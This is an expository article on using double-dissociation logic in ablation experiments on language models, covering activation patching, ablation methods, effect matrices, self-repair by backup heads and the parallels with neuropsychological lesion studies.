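# Double dissociation and entanglement controls in ablation experiments on language models

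## Circuits, ablation and the lesion method

In a double dissociation, one injury impairs one ability and spares another, and a second injury does the reverse. Neuropsychologists have used this pattern since the 1950s to argue that two mental abilities depend on different parts of the brain. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, now run the same kind of experiment on language models. They look for the parts of a model that produce one behaviour, such as recalling a fact, disable them, and check whether that behaviour fails while another, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, survives. Then they disable the parts behind the second behaviour and check for the opposite result.

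Disabling parts of a model usually makes it worse at many things. For example, a model that can no longer find a name in its prompt will fail most tests that involve names, even those meant to measure something else. Experimenters therefore also test abilities that the damage should not affect, to check for entanglement. Entanglement is harm to a capability outside the target that exceeds the harm from disabling the same number of randomly chosen parts of the same type.

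### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers), and updates those vectors layer by layer. It then turns the final vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for what comes next.

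Most work on circuits uses a picture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They call the running vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector that stands for the token by itself, and every later part of the model adds its output to it. The stream does no computing of its own, so at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier parts.

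The model computes with two kinds of parts, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves information between tokens by reading from the stream at one token and writing to the stream at another. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the model predicts the next word at the position of "in", so some head has to carry information about the Colosseum to that position. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, so it makes sense to remove one and leave the others running. An MLP block works on one token at a time. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the stream, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of its own fixed vector back to the stream. Elhage and colleagues reported much less success in understanding MLP blocks than heads, and mostly studied toy models without MLP blocks.

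The number of parts in a model depends on the unit the experimenter chooses. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied open models with roughly two to four billion parameters. Those models had 234 to 1,188 parts counting attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and 229,376 to 350,208 counting single neurons. Some researchers use another unit, the learned feature, which a second network extracts from the model's activations.

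Whatever one part of a transformer writes to the residual stream can reach every part in every later layer, so disabling a head in layer 3 changes the input to everything above it. Many components also share the stream's limited dimensions. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a 50-layer model, where the neurons in the first half outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1. However, each head works with a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads can easily write to slices that do not overlap. A transformer can therefore have separate machinery for separate behaviours but does not need to, and only experiments on a trained model can show whether it does.

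### Finding a circuit by comparing two prompts

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts that researchers hold causally responsible for a behaviour. They usually search for circuits with activation patching, which uses two prompts that differ in one respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, the numbers that each part outputs. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, but replaces one part's activation with the saved one and lets the later layers recompute. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that part carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating the swap for every head and block shows which parts matter.

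The comparison is designed to pick out the parts of the model that respond to differences between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English and ask where a landmark is, so a part that handles only these shared features has nearly the same activation in both runs, and swapping it changes little. Changing the partner prompt picks out different parts. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" to find where the model represents the prompt's language, and a pair ending in "the city of" and "the country of" to find what determines which fact about the Colosseum the model outputs.

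A circuit is therefore tied more directly to a contrast between prompts than to a behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, that the partner prompt largely defines the task. Their example is indirect object identification, the most studied task in the field, where the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the partner prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than producing the right name. In a dissociation experiment, two circuits may therefore look separate because the experimenter built the two sets of prompt pairs differently.

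Patching can also be done in either of two directions. Copying activations from the altered prompt into the original run shows which parts the behaviour needs, while copying them from the original run into the altered one shows which parts are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates to explain why the results differ. If a behaviour requires both part A and part B (an AND gate), breaking either one disrupts it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either part suffices (an OR gate), restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking only one has no effect because the other still works.

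The second case occurs in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 117 million parameters. Certain attention heads copy the right name in indirect object identification, and when researchers disable one of them, backup heads that were nearly inactive begin to copy the name. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. An experimenter who disables only the main heads will therefore underestimate how much they contribute.

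Activation patching needs a fresh run of the model for every part and every pair of prompts. That is slow for a few hundred heads and blocks and hopeless for the finest units in the largest models, which, as *AtP* (2024) points out, may number in the billions. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut. Let $M$ be the score of interest, usually the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Let $a$ be a part's activation in the current run and $a + \delta$ its activation in the run on the other prompt. Activation patching measures the true effect of the swap,

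$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a),$$

and attribution patching estimates it by a straight line:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ is the rate at which the score changes as the activation changes. One backward pass, as used in training, computes this gradient for every part of the model, so scoring them all takes only two forward runs and one backward run. Nanda estimated that scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL takes about 30,000 times less computation this way.

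Attribution patching approximates a curved function with a straight line, so its estimates can be inaccurate. Nanda recommended using it to generate hypotheses and checking them with slower methods. He found that it worked decently for small pieces, such as the output of a single head, but badly for the whole residual stream. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that the leading term of the error is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. This term depends mainly on how the later layers respond to the swap. It can't be predicted from the curvature of the patched part, because the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). An experimenter can compute the term with one extra backward pass and use it to flag and correct suspect estimates.

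Attribution patching's errors are also regular. In a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error. On a factual completion task, corrections learned from exact measurements on a few prompts cut the error in each component's average effect by 75 to 79 per cent. Low-compute scores for single components are becoming fairly trustworthy.

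But a dissociation experiment disables many parts together, and neither method measures the combined effect. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate scores for single parts do not show that the resulting circuit is right when all of it is intervened on at once. Mueller and colleagues report a result consistent with this. Exact patching of single connections between parts matched or beat every faster method on indirect object identification in GPT-2, but several approximate methods did far better on the same task in Qwen-2.5, a small model from Alibaba. They offer two explanations: effects measured one at a time may predict joint effects badly, and the exact method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples.

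The experimenter also has to choose a cutoff for the scores. Li and Subramani kept the top-scoring 1 to 30 per cent of parts for each of 1,000 prompts and then, for their main results, kept the parts that recurred in at least half of those prompts. They used two scoring methods, and the two resulting circuits of heads and blocks for the same task had an average Jaccard index (the parts they share divided by all the parts in either) of 0.23. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a similar sensitivity to the choice of score and to how the experimenter alters the prompt. So when a dissociation fails to appear, the search may have returned the wrong parts.

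### Three ways to disable a part

Ablation disables chosen parts of a model during a run by overwriting their activations, without changing the model's weights. The three common kinds differ in what the experimenter writes in place of the original activations. Suppose an attention head outputs only two numbers. The first is about 4 on every prompt about a landmark. The second is 3 for the Colosseum, −3 for the Louvre, and 0 on average over many landmarks. On "The Colosseum is in", the head normally outputs (4, 3).

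Zero ablation replaces this with (0, 0). This removes the information about the Colosseum, but also the constant 4, which later layers may have come to depend on during training. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero ablation the more aggressive choice because all parts share one stream, so zeroing a part that is irrelevant to the task can still give later, relevant parts an input unlike anything they normally receive.

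Mean ablation replaces the part's output with its average over a reference set of prompts, which here is (4, 0). This keeps what the landmark prompts have in common and removes what distinguishes the Colosseum. The result depends on the reference set, since an average over general text would not preserve the 4.

The third kind takes the activation from another prompt. If the source is the Louvre prompt, the head outputs (4, −3), which gives the model a specific wrong landmark, so it may well answer "Paris". This is activation patching used to break a behaviour. The source can be a matched partner, like the Louvre prompt, or a random draw from the dataset, which is usually called resample ablation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses a less common variant that replaces the activation with a constant optimised to do as little harm as possible. Different kinds of ablation can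 produce different drops in performance for the same circuit, so a reported drop means little unless the experimenter states which kind was used.

### From patients to models

The design is much older than language models. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca described a patient who could say only the nonsense word "Tan" but still understood speech. After the patient died, Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe. Carl Wernicke later described patients with damage further back, in the temporal lobe, who spoke fluently but incoherently and could not understand speech.

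Broca's patient Tan, who could understand language but barely speak, proves little on his own. Speaking may simply be harder than understanding, so that any brain damage impairs it first. A patient of Wernicke's had the opposite loss, which is hard to explain this way, and the two cases became the classic evidence that producing and understanding language depend on different brain areas. The contrast is less clear than textbooks suggest, because the speech of Wernicke's patient was jumbled, and neurologists now think that language in the brain is more complicated than either physician supposed.

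Hans-Lukas Teuber, a psychologist who studied the brain injuries of Second World War veterans, coined the term "double dissociation" in 1955. The British neuropsychologist Tim Shallice wrote the standard account of the method in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), a book about what can be inferred about the normal mind from patients' patterns of loss. Shallice graded dissociations by strength and was cautious about inferring separate modules from them, an inference that is still disputed.

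In patients, accident or disease usually determines where the lesion is, and its edges rarely match the boundaries between the parts of the brain that a theory distinguishes. Nobody can reverse the damage, and often nobody tested the patient beforehand. Surgeons removed parts of both of Henry Molaison's medial temporal lobes in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, and he became so important to memory research partly because researchers knew which tissue was missing. A double dissociation also normally compares two patients, whose brains may have differed before either was damaged.

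An experimenter working with a language model has none of these problems. She can choose what to lesion down to a single neuron, undo the lesion by running the model again without it, and test both lesions in the same model on the same items. She can also repeat a lesion exactly, or make a hundred random lesions of the same size for comparison.

A circuit search selects parts of a model because they affect the behaviour being studied, whereas nobody chooses a stroke patient's lesion for its effect on speech. Ablating those parts is therefore almost guaranteed to cause some loss on the prompts that guided the search, which is why Li and Subramani measured accuracy on 200 prompts that played no role in finding their circuits. Repeating the same ablation on the same prompt gives the same result every time, so only new prompts and new models can show that the result is general. Compensation is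 also faster than in an injured brain, which may take months to reorganise. Backup heads compensate within the same run, before the experimenter has seen any output.

Like neuropsychologists studying patients with brain lesions, researchers who ablate parts of a language model ask whether two behaviours depend on separate parts or on largely the same ones.

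## What counts as a double dissociation

A double dissociation needs two lesions with opposite effects, but this definition does not specify how much performance must drop or what the drop should be compared with. In a language model, the lesions are ablations, and the experimenter measures their effects on behaviour classes. A behaviour class is a set of test items that call for one kind of behaviour, such as recalling facts or agreeing with a user.

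### The effect matrix

The experimenter first measures the intact model's accuracy on each class, then ablates one circuit at a time and measures every class again. Let $d(X,Y)$ be the drop in accuracy on class $Y$ after ablating circuit $X$:

$$d(X,Y) = \text{acc}(Y) - \text{acc}(Y \mid X \text{ ablated}).$$

The effect matrix is the table of these drops, with one row for each ablated circuit and one column for each behaviour class. With two circuits and two classes, the diagonal holds the drop that each ablation causes on its own class, $d(A,A)$ and $d(B,B)$, and the other two cells hold the cross-effects, $d(A,B)$ and $d(B,A)$. Larger matrices have the same layout. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 46 tasks, which gives 2,070 cells off the diagonal.

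In a double dissociation, the diagonal drops are large and the cross-effects are small. The experimenter has to compare cells within both rows and columns to establish this.

### Rows and columns

A row comparison keeps the ablation fixed and changes the class: $d(A,A)$ should exceed $d(A,B)$, and $d(B,B)$ should exceed $d(B,A)$. Some ablations are more destructive than others, perhaps because the circuit has more parts or because many later layers rely on its output. This can't explain a gap within a row, since a single ablation produced both numbers. But the gap could arise because one class is harder, since almost any damage may lower performance on the harder class first.

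A column comparison keeps the class fixed and changes the ablation. $d(A,A)$ should exceed $d(B,A)$, and $d(B,B)$ should exceed $d(A,B)$. The model answers the same items under both ablations, so unequal difficulty can't explain the gap. The first inequality alone could hold because ablating circuit A is more destructive in general. The second rules this out, because it requires ablating circuit A to do less damage to class B than ablating circuit B does.

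Shallice showed that the two rows together do not rule out difficulty, even though one would expect a harder class to suffer more under both ablations. The philosopher Davies sets out Shallice's argument in *Double Dissociation* (2010), which relies on the fact that performance on different tasks can decline along different curves as damage grows. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) gives an example with two patients who have lost different amounts of one shared capacity, such as working memory. Performance on task A falls in proportion to the loss, while performance on task C hardly changes until about 30 per cent of the capacity has gone, and then falls steeply. A patient who has lost 25 per cent does better on C than on A, and a patient who has lost 70 per cent does the reverse. Their rows show opposite patterns although the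 patients differ only in how much of the capacity they have lost.

The columns give the right answer here, because the second patient does worse than the first on both tasks. More generally, suppose that both classes draw on one shared resource and that losing more of it never improves performance. Whichever ablation removes more of the resource must then do at least as much damage as the other to both classes, so the order of the ablations can't reverse between columns. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, a paper on visual perception, proves this for any two measures that depend monotonically on a single source.

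If the monotonic assumption holds, the columns alone rule out a single shared resource. The rows are still needed to test whether circuit A matters more for class A than for class B, which is what a researcher claims by calling it the circuit for A. Published summaries often report only one of these comparisons. For instance, the specificity gap in Li and Subramani is a column comparison. It is the drop on a task from ablating its own circuit minus the mean drop from ablating other tasks' circuits.

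### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An intact model answers 90 per cent of class A items correctly and 80 per cent of class B items. With circuit A ablated it scores 40 and 76, and with circuit B ablated it scores 87 and 35. The effect matrix, in percentage points, is:

| | Drop on class A | Drop on class B |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate circuit A | 90 − 40 = 50 | 80 − 76 = 4 |
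| Ablate circuit B | 90 − 87 = 3 | 80 − 35 = 45 |

Within each row, 50 exceeds 4 and 45 exceeds 3. Within each column, 50 exceeds 3 and 45 exceeds 4. All four differences are large and in the direction a double dissociation requires, and both cross-effects are small.

A single number, the interaction, summarises the pattern:

$$I = d(A,A) + d(B,B) - d(A,B) - d(B,A) = 50 + 45 - 4 - 3 = 88.$$

If each drop were the sum of a fixed effect for the ablation and a fixed sensitivity for the class, the terms would cancel and the interaction $I$ would be zero. A positive $I$ therefore shows that the damage depends on the combination of ablated circuit and class.

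However, the interaction is also a sum of gaps. Here it equals the two row gaps added together (46 + 42) and the two column gaps added together (47 + 41). One large gap can therefore produce a large interaction on its own. Consider a second invented matrix with the same baselines:

| | Drop on class A | Drop on class B |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate circuit A | 60 | 10 |
| Ablate circuit B | 20 | 20 |

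The interaction is 60 + 20 − 10 − 20 = 50, but the row gaps are 50 for circuit A and 0 for circuit B. Ablating circuit B lowers the model's score by 20 points on each class, so the table doesn't justify calling it the circuit for B. It may consist of parts that both behaviours need. Each class still drops more when its own circuit is ablated than when the other is (60 against 20 for class A, and 20 against 10 for class B), so one shared resource can't explain the whole matrix. The experimenter has found something specific to class A but not to class B.

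Whether the harm is "equal" also depends on the scale. Twenty points is 22 per cent of a baseline of 90 and 25 per cent of a baseline of 80, so in proportional terms, ablating circuit B harms its own class slightly more. The direction of a column comparison is the same on both scales, because both of its numbers refer to the same items and the same baseline. I would not trust a row gap that appears on one reasonable scale and vanishes on another.

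*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a pattern close to the second matrix after ablating groups of learned features tied to country facts, word translation and verb transformation. Ablating the country-fact features left accuracy at or near 100 per cent in most cases. Ablating the verb-transformation features lowered accuracy on every task, with the lowest accuracies between 62 and 73 per cent. The verb-transformation results do not support the paper's description of its components as "generally fairly specific".

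The size of the gaps matters as well as their direction. Neuropsychologists call a dissociation classical if the patient performs within the normal range on the spared task, and strong if the patient is impaired on both tasks but far more on one. With any cutoff for "normal", a patient can score just above it on one task and just below it on the other. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray, in *Wanted* (2003), therefore proposed that the patient's two scores must also differ significantly from each other. The same caution applies to a model, since a drop of four percentage points on a 200-item test is a net change of only eight answers.

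Bates and colleagues add that the gap between two scores should be judged against how strongly the scores are correlated. If the correlation is strong, even a modest gap is unusual. They applied several definitions of a dissociation to two large samples of neurological patients and found that definitions that ignored the correlation could miss many dissociated cases, especially when the measures were highly correlated. Experimenters can estimate this correlation in a language model by making many different ablations and recording the drop in both scores each time.

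Few pairs may pass when a double-dissociation test requires each loss to be specific. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) describes an analysis that removed candidate mechanisms, such as surprisal (how unexpected a word is), from features used to compare models with brains. A loss counted as specific only if it was larger than the losses on mechanisms other than the one removed. One of 300 pairwise double-dissociation tests passed. The tests concerned features rather than a model's behaviour, so the pass rate is weak evidence about circuits for recall or agreement, but it does show that removing a mechanism can cause a loss that isn't specific to it.

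### Results that resemble a double dissociation

A single dissociation fills in only one row of the matrix. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, reports a clear example in Pythia-160m, a small open model. He ablated its strongest induction head, an attention head that helps the model continue a repeated sequence by finding where the sequence occurred before. This impaired copying more than ablating any of 24 random heads did, but the model's preference for real words over illegal letter strings barely changed, at 1.009 times its original size. He concluded that the two mechanisms are dissociable, but he did not ablate the parts that distinguish words from letter strings, so copying may just be more fragile.

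Finding the second dissociation can overturn a theory that explains the first. After surgery damaged his memory, Henry Molaison could repeat six digits but could not form new long-term memories. Psychologists in the 1960s could explain this with a chain in which information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory, so that damage to the last stage left the earlier one intact. Then, as Davies recounts, Elizabeth Warrington and Shallice described a patient, KF, who could recall only the first of two digits yet learned new material normally, which the chain could not explain. Transformers process information in layers, so a single dissociation in a language model might be explained in the same way. One behaviour may need everything the other needs, plus a further step.

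Circuit overlap is a different kind of evidence because it measures which parts two circuits share, not what happens when either one is disabled. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) concludes that these circuits are "largely dissociated", based on low structural overlap together with cross-task faithfulness. Faithfulness usually means how much of a model's performance remains when everything outside a circuit is disabled. A linguistic circuit that can't do arithmetic by itself may still contain parts required for arithmetic. Testing this requires ablating the linguistic circuit, leaving the rest of the model running, and measuring performance on arithmetic.

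Overlap between lesions can also mislead in the other direction. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes searches for sets of attention heads whose loss makes a model's output resemble that of patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. Two sets of sizes $|L_1|$ and $|L_2|$ drawn at random from a model's $N$ heads would share $|L_1||L_2|/N$ heads on average. Across 13 pairs of lesions that each reached their target, the Broca and Wernicke sets shared 517 heads, against 165 expected by chance. In Pythia-6.9B, one Wernicke lesion was a single head that also belonged to the 578-head Broca lesion. The overlap is therefore 100% of the smaller lesion, but the Jaccard index is below 0.002. Neither figure measures what each lesion does to each behaviour.

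A comparison with random heads can look even more like a double dissociation, since it involves two ablations with very different results. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, uses the term for this comparison. He studied how retrieval heads, which are attention heads that copy information from earlier in the prompt, depend on rotary position encoding. This standard method of encoding token positions in transformers rotates the vectors that heads use to match tokens. To test whether the retrieval heads matter at all, he hid a sentence containing a random five-character passphrase in a long stretch of book text and asked the model for the passphrase.

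The intact OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, found the target every time. It never found the target with its 87 detected retrieval heads disabled, but still found it every time with 87 randomly chosen other heads disabled. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling 58 retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 100 to 58 per cent, while disabling 58 random heads had no effect. Bayram describes the result as a double dissociation that holds in two model families.

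This experiment fills only one column of the effect matrix, because it compares two ablations on a single behaviour class. The random heads are not a second circuit, since nobody expects them to be responsible for a second behaviour, and no test showed that ablating them damaged any behaviour more than ablating the retrieval heads did. The retrieval heads might therefore just be more important to the model in general. A model that had lost the ability to produce coherent text would also score zero on the passphrase test. Repeating the experiment in Qwen shows that the result is not peculiar to OLMo, but it still tests only one behaviour class.

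Bayram measured a second ability in a related experiment. He zeroed the 16 dimensions with the slowest rotation in each of OLMo's 30 strongest retrieval heads. Passphrase accuracy fell from 100 to 88.5 per cent, while perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by only 0.9 per cent. This is evidence of a single dissociation in OLMo, although accuracy and perplexity have no common scale. In Qwen, the same intervention raised perplexity by 10 per cent. Zeroing these dimensions is also much milder than disabling whole heads, so the result can't show that the 87-head ablation left any other ability intact.

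The random-head comparison still shows that the loss of retrieval did not come merely from disabling 87 heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) requires a causal claim about a head to rest on an effect larger than that of matched controls, measured on data not used to choose the heads. A double dissociation needs more. Bayram could have attempted one by also finding and disabling the heads that OLMo uses to recall facts from its weights, then testing both recall and passphrase retrieval after each ablation.

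### Reading and writing in one model

Some pairs of abilities may be impossible to test for double dissociation in language models. Reading and writing doubly dissociate in people: patients with pure alexia can write but not read, and the reverse is true of patients with pure agraphia. Saldaña Ulloa set out to test whether comprehension and production also doubly dissociate in these models, expecting them to fail together. He tried three designs and withdrew all of them.

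He did get a result from the models' weights by comparing two matrices. The first, which he calls the reading code, turns input tokens into vectors. The second, the writing code, turns vectors into scores for output tokens. On an index where 0 means as unrelated as two random matrices and 1 means identical, six Pythia models scored between 0.23 and 0.35. He calls this similarity "entanglement", though measuring it doesn't involve damaging any ability, and he stresses that the two matrices are only an analogy for the brain's reading and writing systems.

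The behavioural designs began with a two-by-two table of comprehension and production. An item counted as comprehended if the model gave the correct written form a higher probability than a competitor, and as produced if the model wrote the correct form when it always chose its most probable next token. The model's version of alexia would be an item that it could produce but not comprehend. This is impossible when each form is a single token. If the model writes "their", then "their" was the most probable token in the vocabulary, so it was more probable than the competitor "there". The model therefore comprehends every such item it can produce, before or after an ablation.

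This logic does not always apply to longer forms, but a fair comparison also requires the two forms to have equal numbers of tokens. Only one item in a purpose-built pool of 50 met both conditions under the GPT-2 and Pythia tokenizers. The original test set was also flawed because comprehension was perfect on one group of items and production was zero on a different group, so the totals determined the counts in the cells that should have revealed a dissociation.

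Saldaña Ulloa's next design compared architectures. Pythia has a single stack of layers, whereas an encoder-decoder model such as Google's T5 has one stack that processes the input and another that generates the output. The behavioural part used the same scores and had the same defect. He also measured how differently the two stacks of an encoder-decoder represent the same text, but a model with two stacks will show a large difference and a model with one will show almost none, regardless of what either has learned. Shuffling the words within each sentence, which destroys its meaning and grammar, changed the measured separation by only 0.02 on average across four models, and in two of them it increased the separation. The estimates also depended heavily on the test sentences. Two of the four fell by about a third when hundreds of distinct sentences replaced a few repeated frames.

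Nested successes do not by themselves rule out opposite drops. In principle, comprehension could fall from 95 to 65 per cent while production stayed at 60. The third design, an ablation experiment by Saldaña Ulloa, comes closest to the method described here. It disabled one attention head, attention layer or MLP block at a time and used graded scores instead of right and wrong answers. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the log-probabilities of the correct form, the competitor and the model's top prediction. The comprehension score is $a-b$, and the production score is $a-c$, which equals zero when the model would write the correct form.

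To decide whether an ablation damaged one ability more than the other, he needed a row comparison, which requires a common scale. In GPT-2 the largest production damage was more than 100 times the median, and even after scaling with a method designed to resist outliers, one type of damage had 40 times the variance of the other. The difference between the two therefore mostly reflected the one with the larger variance. He built three indices, but each correlated between 0.94 and 0.99 with its own production term, so the most destructive ablations scored as the most "selective".

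Replacing each damage with its rank across all the ablations fixed the scale, because ranks give both measures the same variance. If $x$ and $y$ are the two ranked damages, then

$$\text{cov}(x-y,\,x+y) = \text{var}(x) - \text{var}(y) = 0,$$

so the difference between the damages no longer tracks their total. The cost was statistical power. The rank difference can't exceed 1, and with several hundred ablations to search through, chance alone produced a maximum of 0.96. That left almost no room for a real effect to stand out.

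He then stopped looking for single selective parts and tested whether the two kinds of damage rise and fall together across all ablations of similar severity. They did in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.22 to 0.48. But both scores contain $a$, so an ablation that changes only the probability of the correct form moves both by the same amount. Changes in $a$ alone accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in production damage and 57 per cent in comprehension damage. Removing the shared term algebraically left a correlation of 0.13, barely distinguishable from chance, and after removing it by regression the correlation was not distinguishable from chance.

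The shared term also causes a problem for the row comparison. Subtracting one unscaled score from the other gives $(a-b)-(a-c) = c-b$, so the correct form's log-probability, $a$, cancels. Unless the correct form is itself the top prediction, the difference depends only on the log-probabilities of two wrong answers.

Saldaña Ulloa concludes that reading and writing are "not separately addressable at all" at the output. Comprehension and production scores both summarise the same probability distribution over the next token, so in his view any two such scores share terms, and removing those terms also removes the signal. He limits this claim to what an experimenter can measure at the output, and grants that the model may still contain separable parts inside. He calls the idea that no such parts exist a conjecture. Elsewhere, however, he writes that the model's behaviour shows no dissociation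 between reading and writing. A test he considers invalid can't support that stronger claim.

I think his general claim goes too far. His own correction uses $b$ and $c$, two quantities from the same distribution that by his account share nothing. The failures come from scoring in two ways the same correct form at the same point in the same text. Recalling a capital city and agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion both depend on next-token probabilities too, but they involve different prompts and answers, so success at one does not logically guarantee success at the other. Saldaña Ulloa leaves open whether a richer test could work for reading and writing, and suggests scoring longer generated passages against a reference or training a model with separate pathways for each.

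## Whether a double dissociation shows separate modules

An effect matrix contains only accuracies. Modularity is a claim about how the model works, namely that different behaviours depend on largely separate parts of it. To get from a crossed pattern of drops to that claim, an experimenter needs four premises:

1. The ablations removed only the named circuits.
2. A class that an ablation leaves unharmed does not use the ablated circuit.
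3. No single system shared by both behaviours could produce the crossed pattern.
4. A circuit whose loss selectively breaks a behaviour performs that behaviour's computation.

Experimenters check premise 1 mainly by comparing each ablation with random ablations of the same size. The other three premises can fail even when an ablation removes exactly what the experimenter intended.

### A spared class may still use the circuit

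Premise 2 fails when other parts of the model compensate for an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. The best-documented case is the backup heads of GPT-2 Small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this compensation. In the intact model, the logit of the correct name exceeds that of the competing name by 2.57 on average. Disabling the three main name-copying heads lowers this margin only to 2.29, because eight backup heads increase their direct contribution to it from 0.57 to 1.68. Disabling the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

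Suppose the three main heads also belonged to a circuit for some other behaviour. An experimenter who ablated that circuit would find indirect object identification almost unimpaired. By premise 2, she would conclude that the task does not use those heads, even though it does in the intact model.

A model can compensate for an ablation even if it has no backup components. Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each component uses it, so if an ablation removes a large contribution and the stream shrinks, the rescaling amplifies what remains. Some heads also normally lower the score of a token that earlier heads have promoted, and they lower it less when those earlier heads are ablated.

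Neuropsychologists have long had to consider that patients may compensate for brain damage. They usually assume that damage can remove components of the mind but can't add new ones, which Max Coltheart calls the subtractivity assumption. Davies points out that a patient who compensates by using intact components in a new way does not violate this assumption. The same is true of backup heads, since an ablation leaves the model's weights unchanged. Subtractivity is therefore too weak to support premise 2, because a behaviour can survive the ablation even if it depended on the removed component before, without anything new being added to the model.

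Backups are also hard to find. A head that does nothing until the main heads fail can look exactly like an irrelevant head to any method that examines one part at a time in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this and propose a method that ablates each candidate head under two conditions. Let $\delta_u$ be the change in the logits when head $u$ is ablated in the intact model, and $\delta_{u \mid S}$ the change when it is ablated after a set $S$ of main heads has already gone. The head's score is

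$$\text{score}(u) = E(\delta_{u \mid S}) - E(\delta_u),$$

where $E$ is the average squared size of the change, giving more weight to tokens that the intact model considers likely. An irrelevant head scores zero because both terms are zero. A head that matters equally under both conditions also scores zero. A backup gets a high score because its effect appears only once the main heads are gone.

The score ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. To test whether the score simply reflected damage, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth and in the harm caused by removing them. When they removed those sets instead, the figure fell to 40 per cent, so the backups respond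 to the loss of particular heads.

They also tested whether the heads they had found carry out the repair. After disabling the main heads, they froze the outputs of the eight top-ranked heads at their values from the intact run, so that these heads could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with about 0.27 when they froze eight random heads, although the random result varied widely. The method's results were weaker outside this circuit. In 12 further tests covering four kinds of heads, its ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

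Damaging a single part may have less effect on a larger model. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed weights in several open models and scored the output for symptoms of aphasia. Zeroing parts of a single layer caused many symptoms in models with about one billion parameters but no detectable symptoms in a model with seven billion. The larger model showed symptoms only when they damaged several layers at once. This could be because the larger model has more redundancy, or because each layer is a smaller share of it.

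A defender of premise 2 can answer that self-repair should rarely produce a false double dissociation, because compensation would have to preserve performance on only class B after the first ablation and only class A after the second. But the way circuits are found makes this coincidence less unlikely. A search for circuit A selects parts whose loss visibly harms class A, so it favours parts that class A can't replace. It doesn't select for parts that class B can't replace, so class B may have backups for them.

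Freezing parts of the model can directly test for this kind of compensation. After ablating circuit A, the experimenter can look for parts that have become more important to class B, freeze them at their intact values, and measure performance on class B again. If performance drops much more than it does when random parts are frozen, that would show that class B had been relying on circuit A. Without this test, intact performance on class B shows only that the model can handle class B without circuit A. That is enough for someone who wants to remove one behaviour without harming another, but it doesn't show how the intact model produces either behaviour.

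### Crossed deficits from one network

The best-known objection to premise 3 comes from connectionism, a programme in psychology that models mental abilities with small trained neural networks. The objection concerns two patients who had lost different parts of their ability to read. One could read 55 per cent of abstract words but only 36 per cent of concrete ones, while the other could read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones. The traditional explanation would be that the brain has separate modules for the two kinds of words.

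Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, produced the same crossed pattern in one network that had learned to read 40 words, some concrete and some abstract. The network mapped a word's spelling to its meaning and then its meaning to its pronunciation. "Clean-up" units received input from the meaning layer and fed back into it, pulling an imprecise pattern towards the meaning of a known word. Removing connections between the spelling units and the next layer mainly harmed the reading of abstract words, while removing connections to these clean-up units mainly harmed the reading of concrete words.

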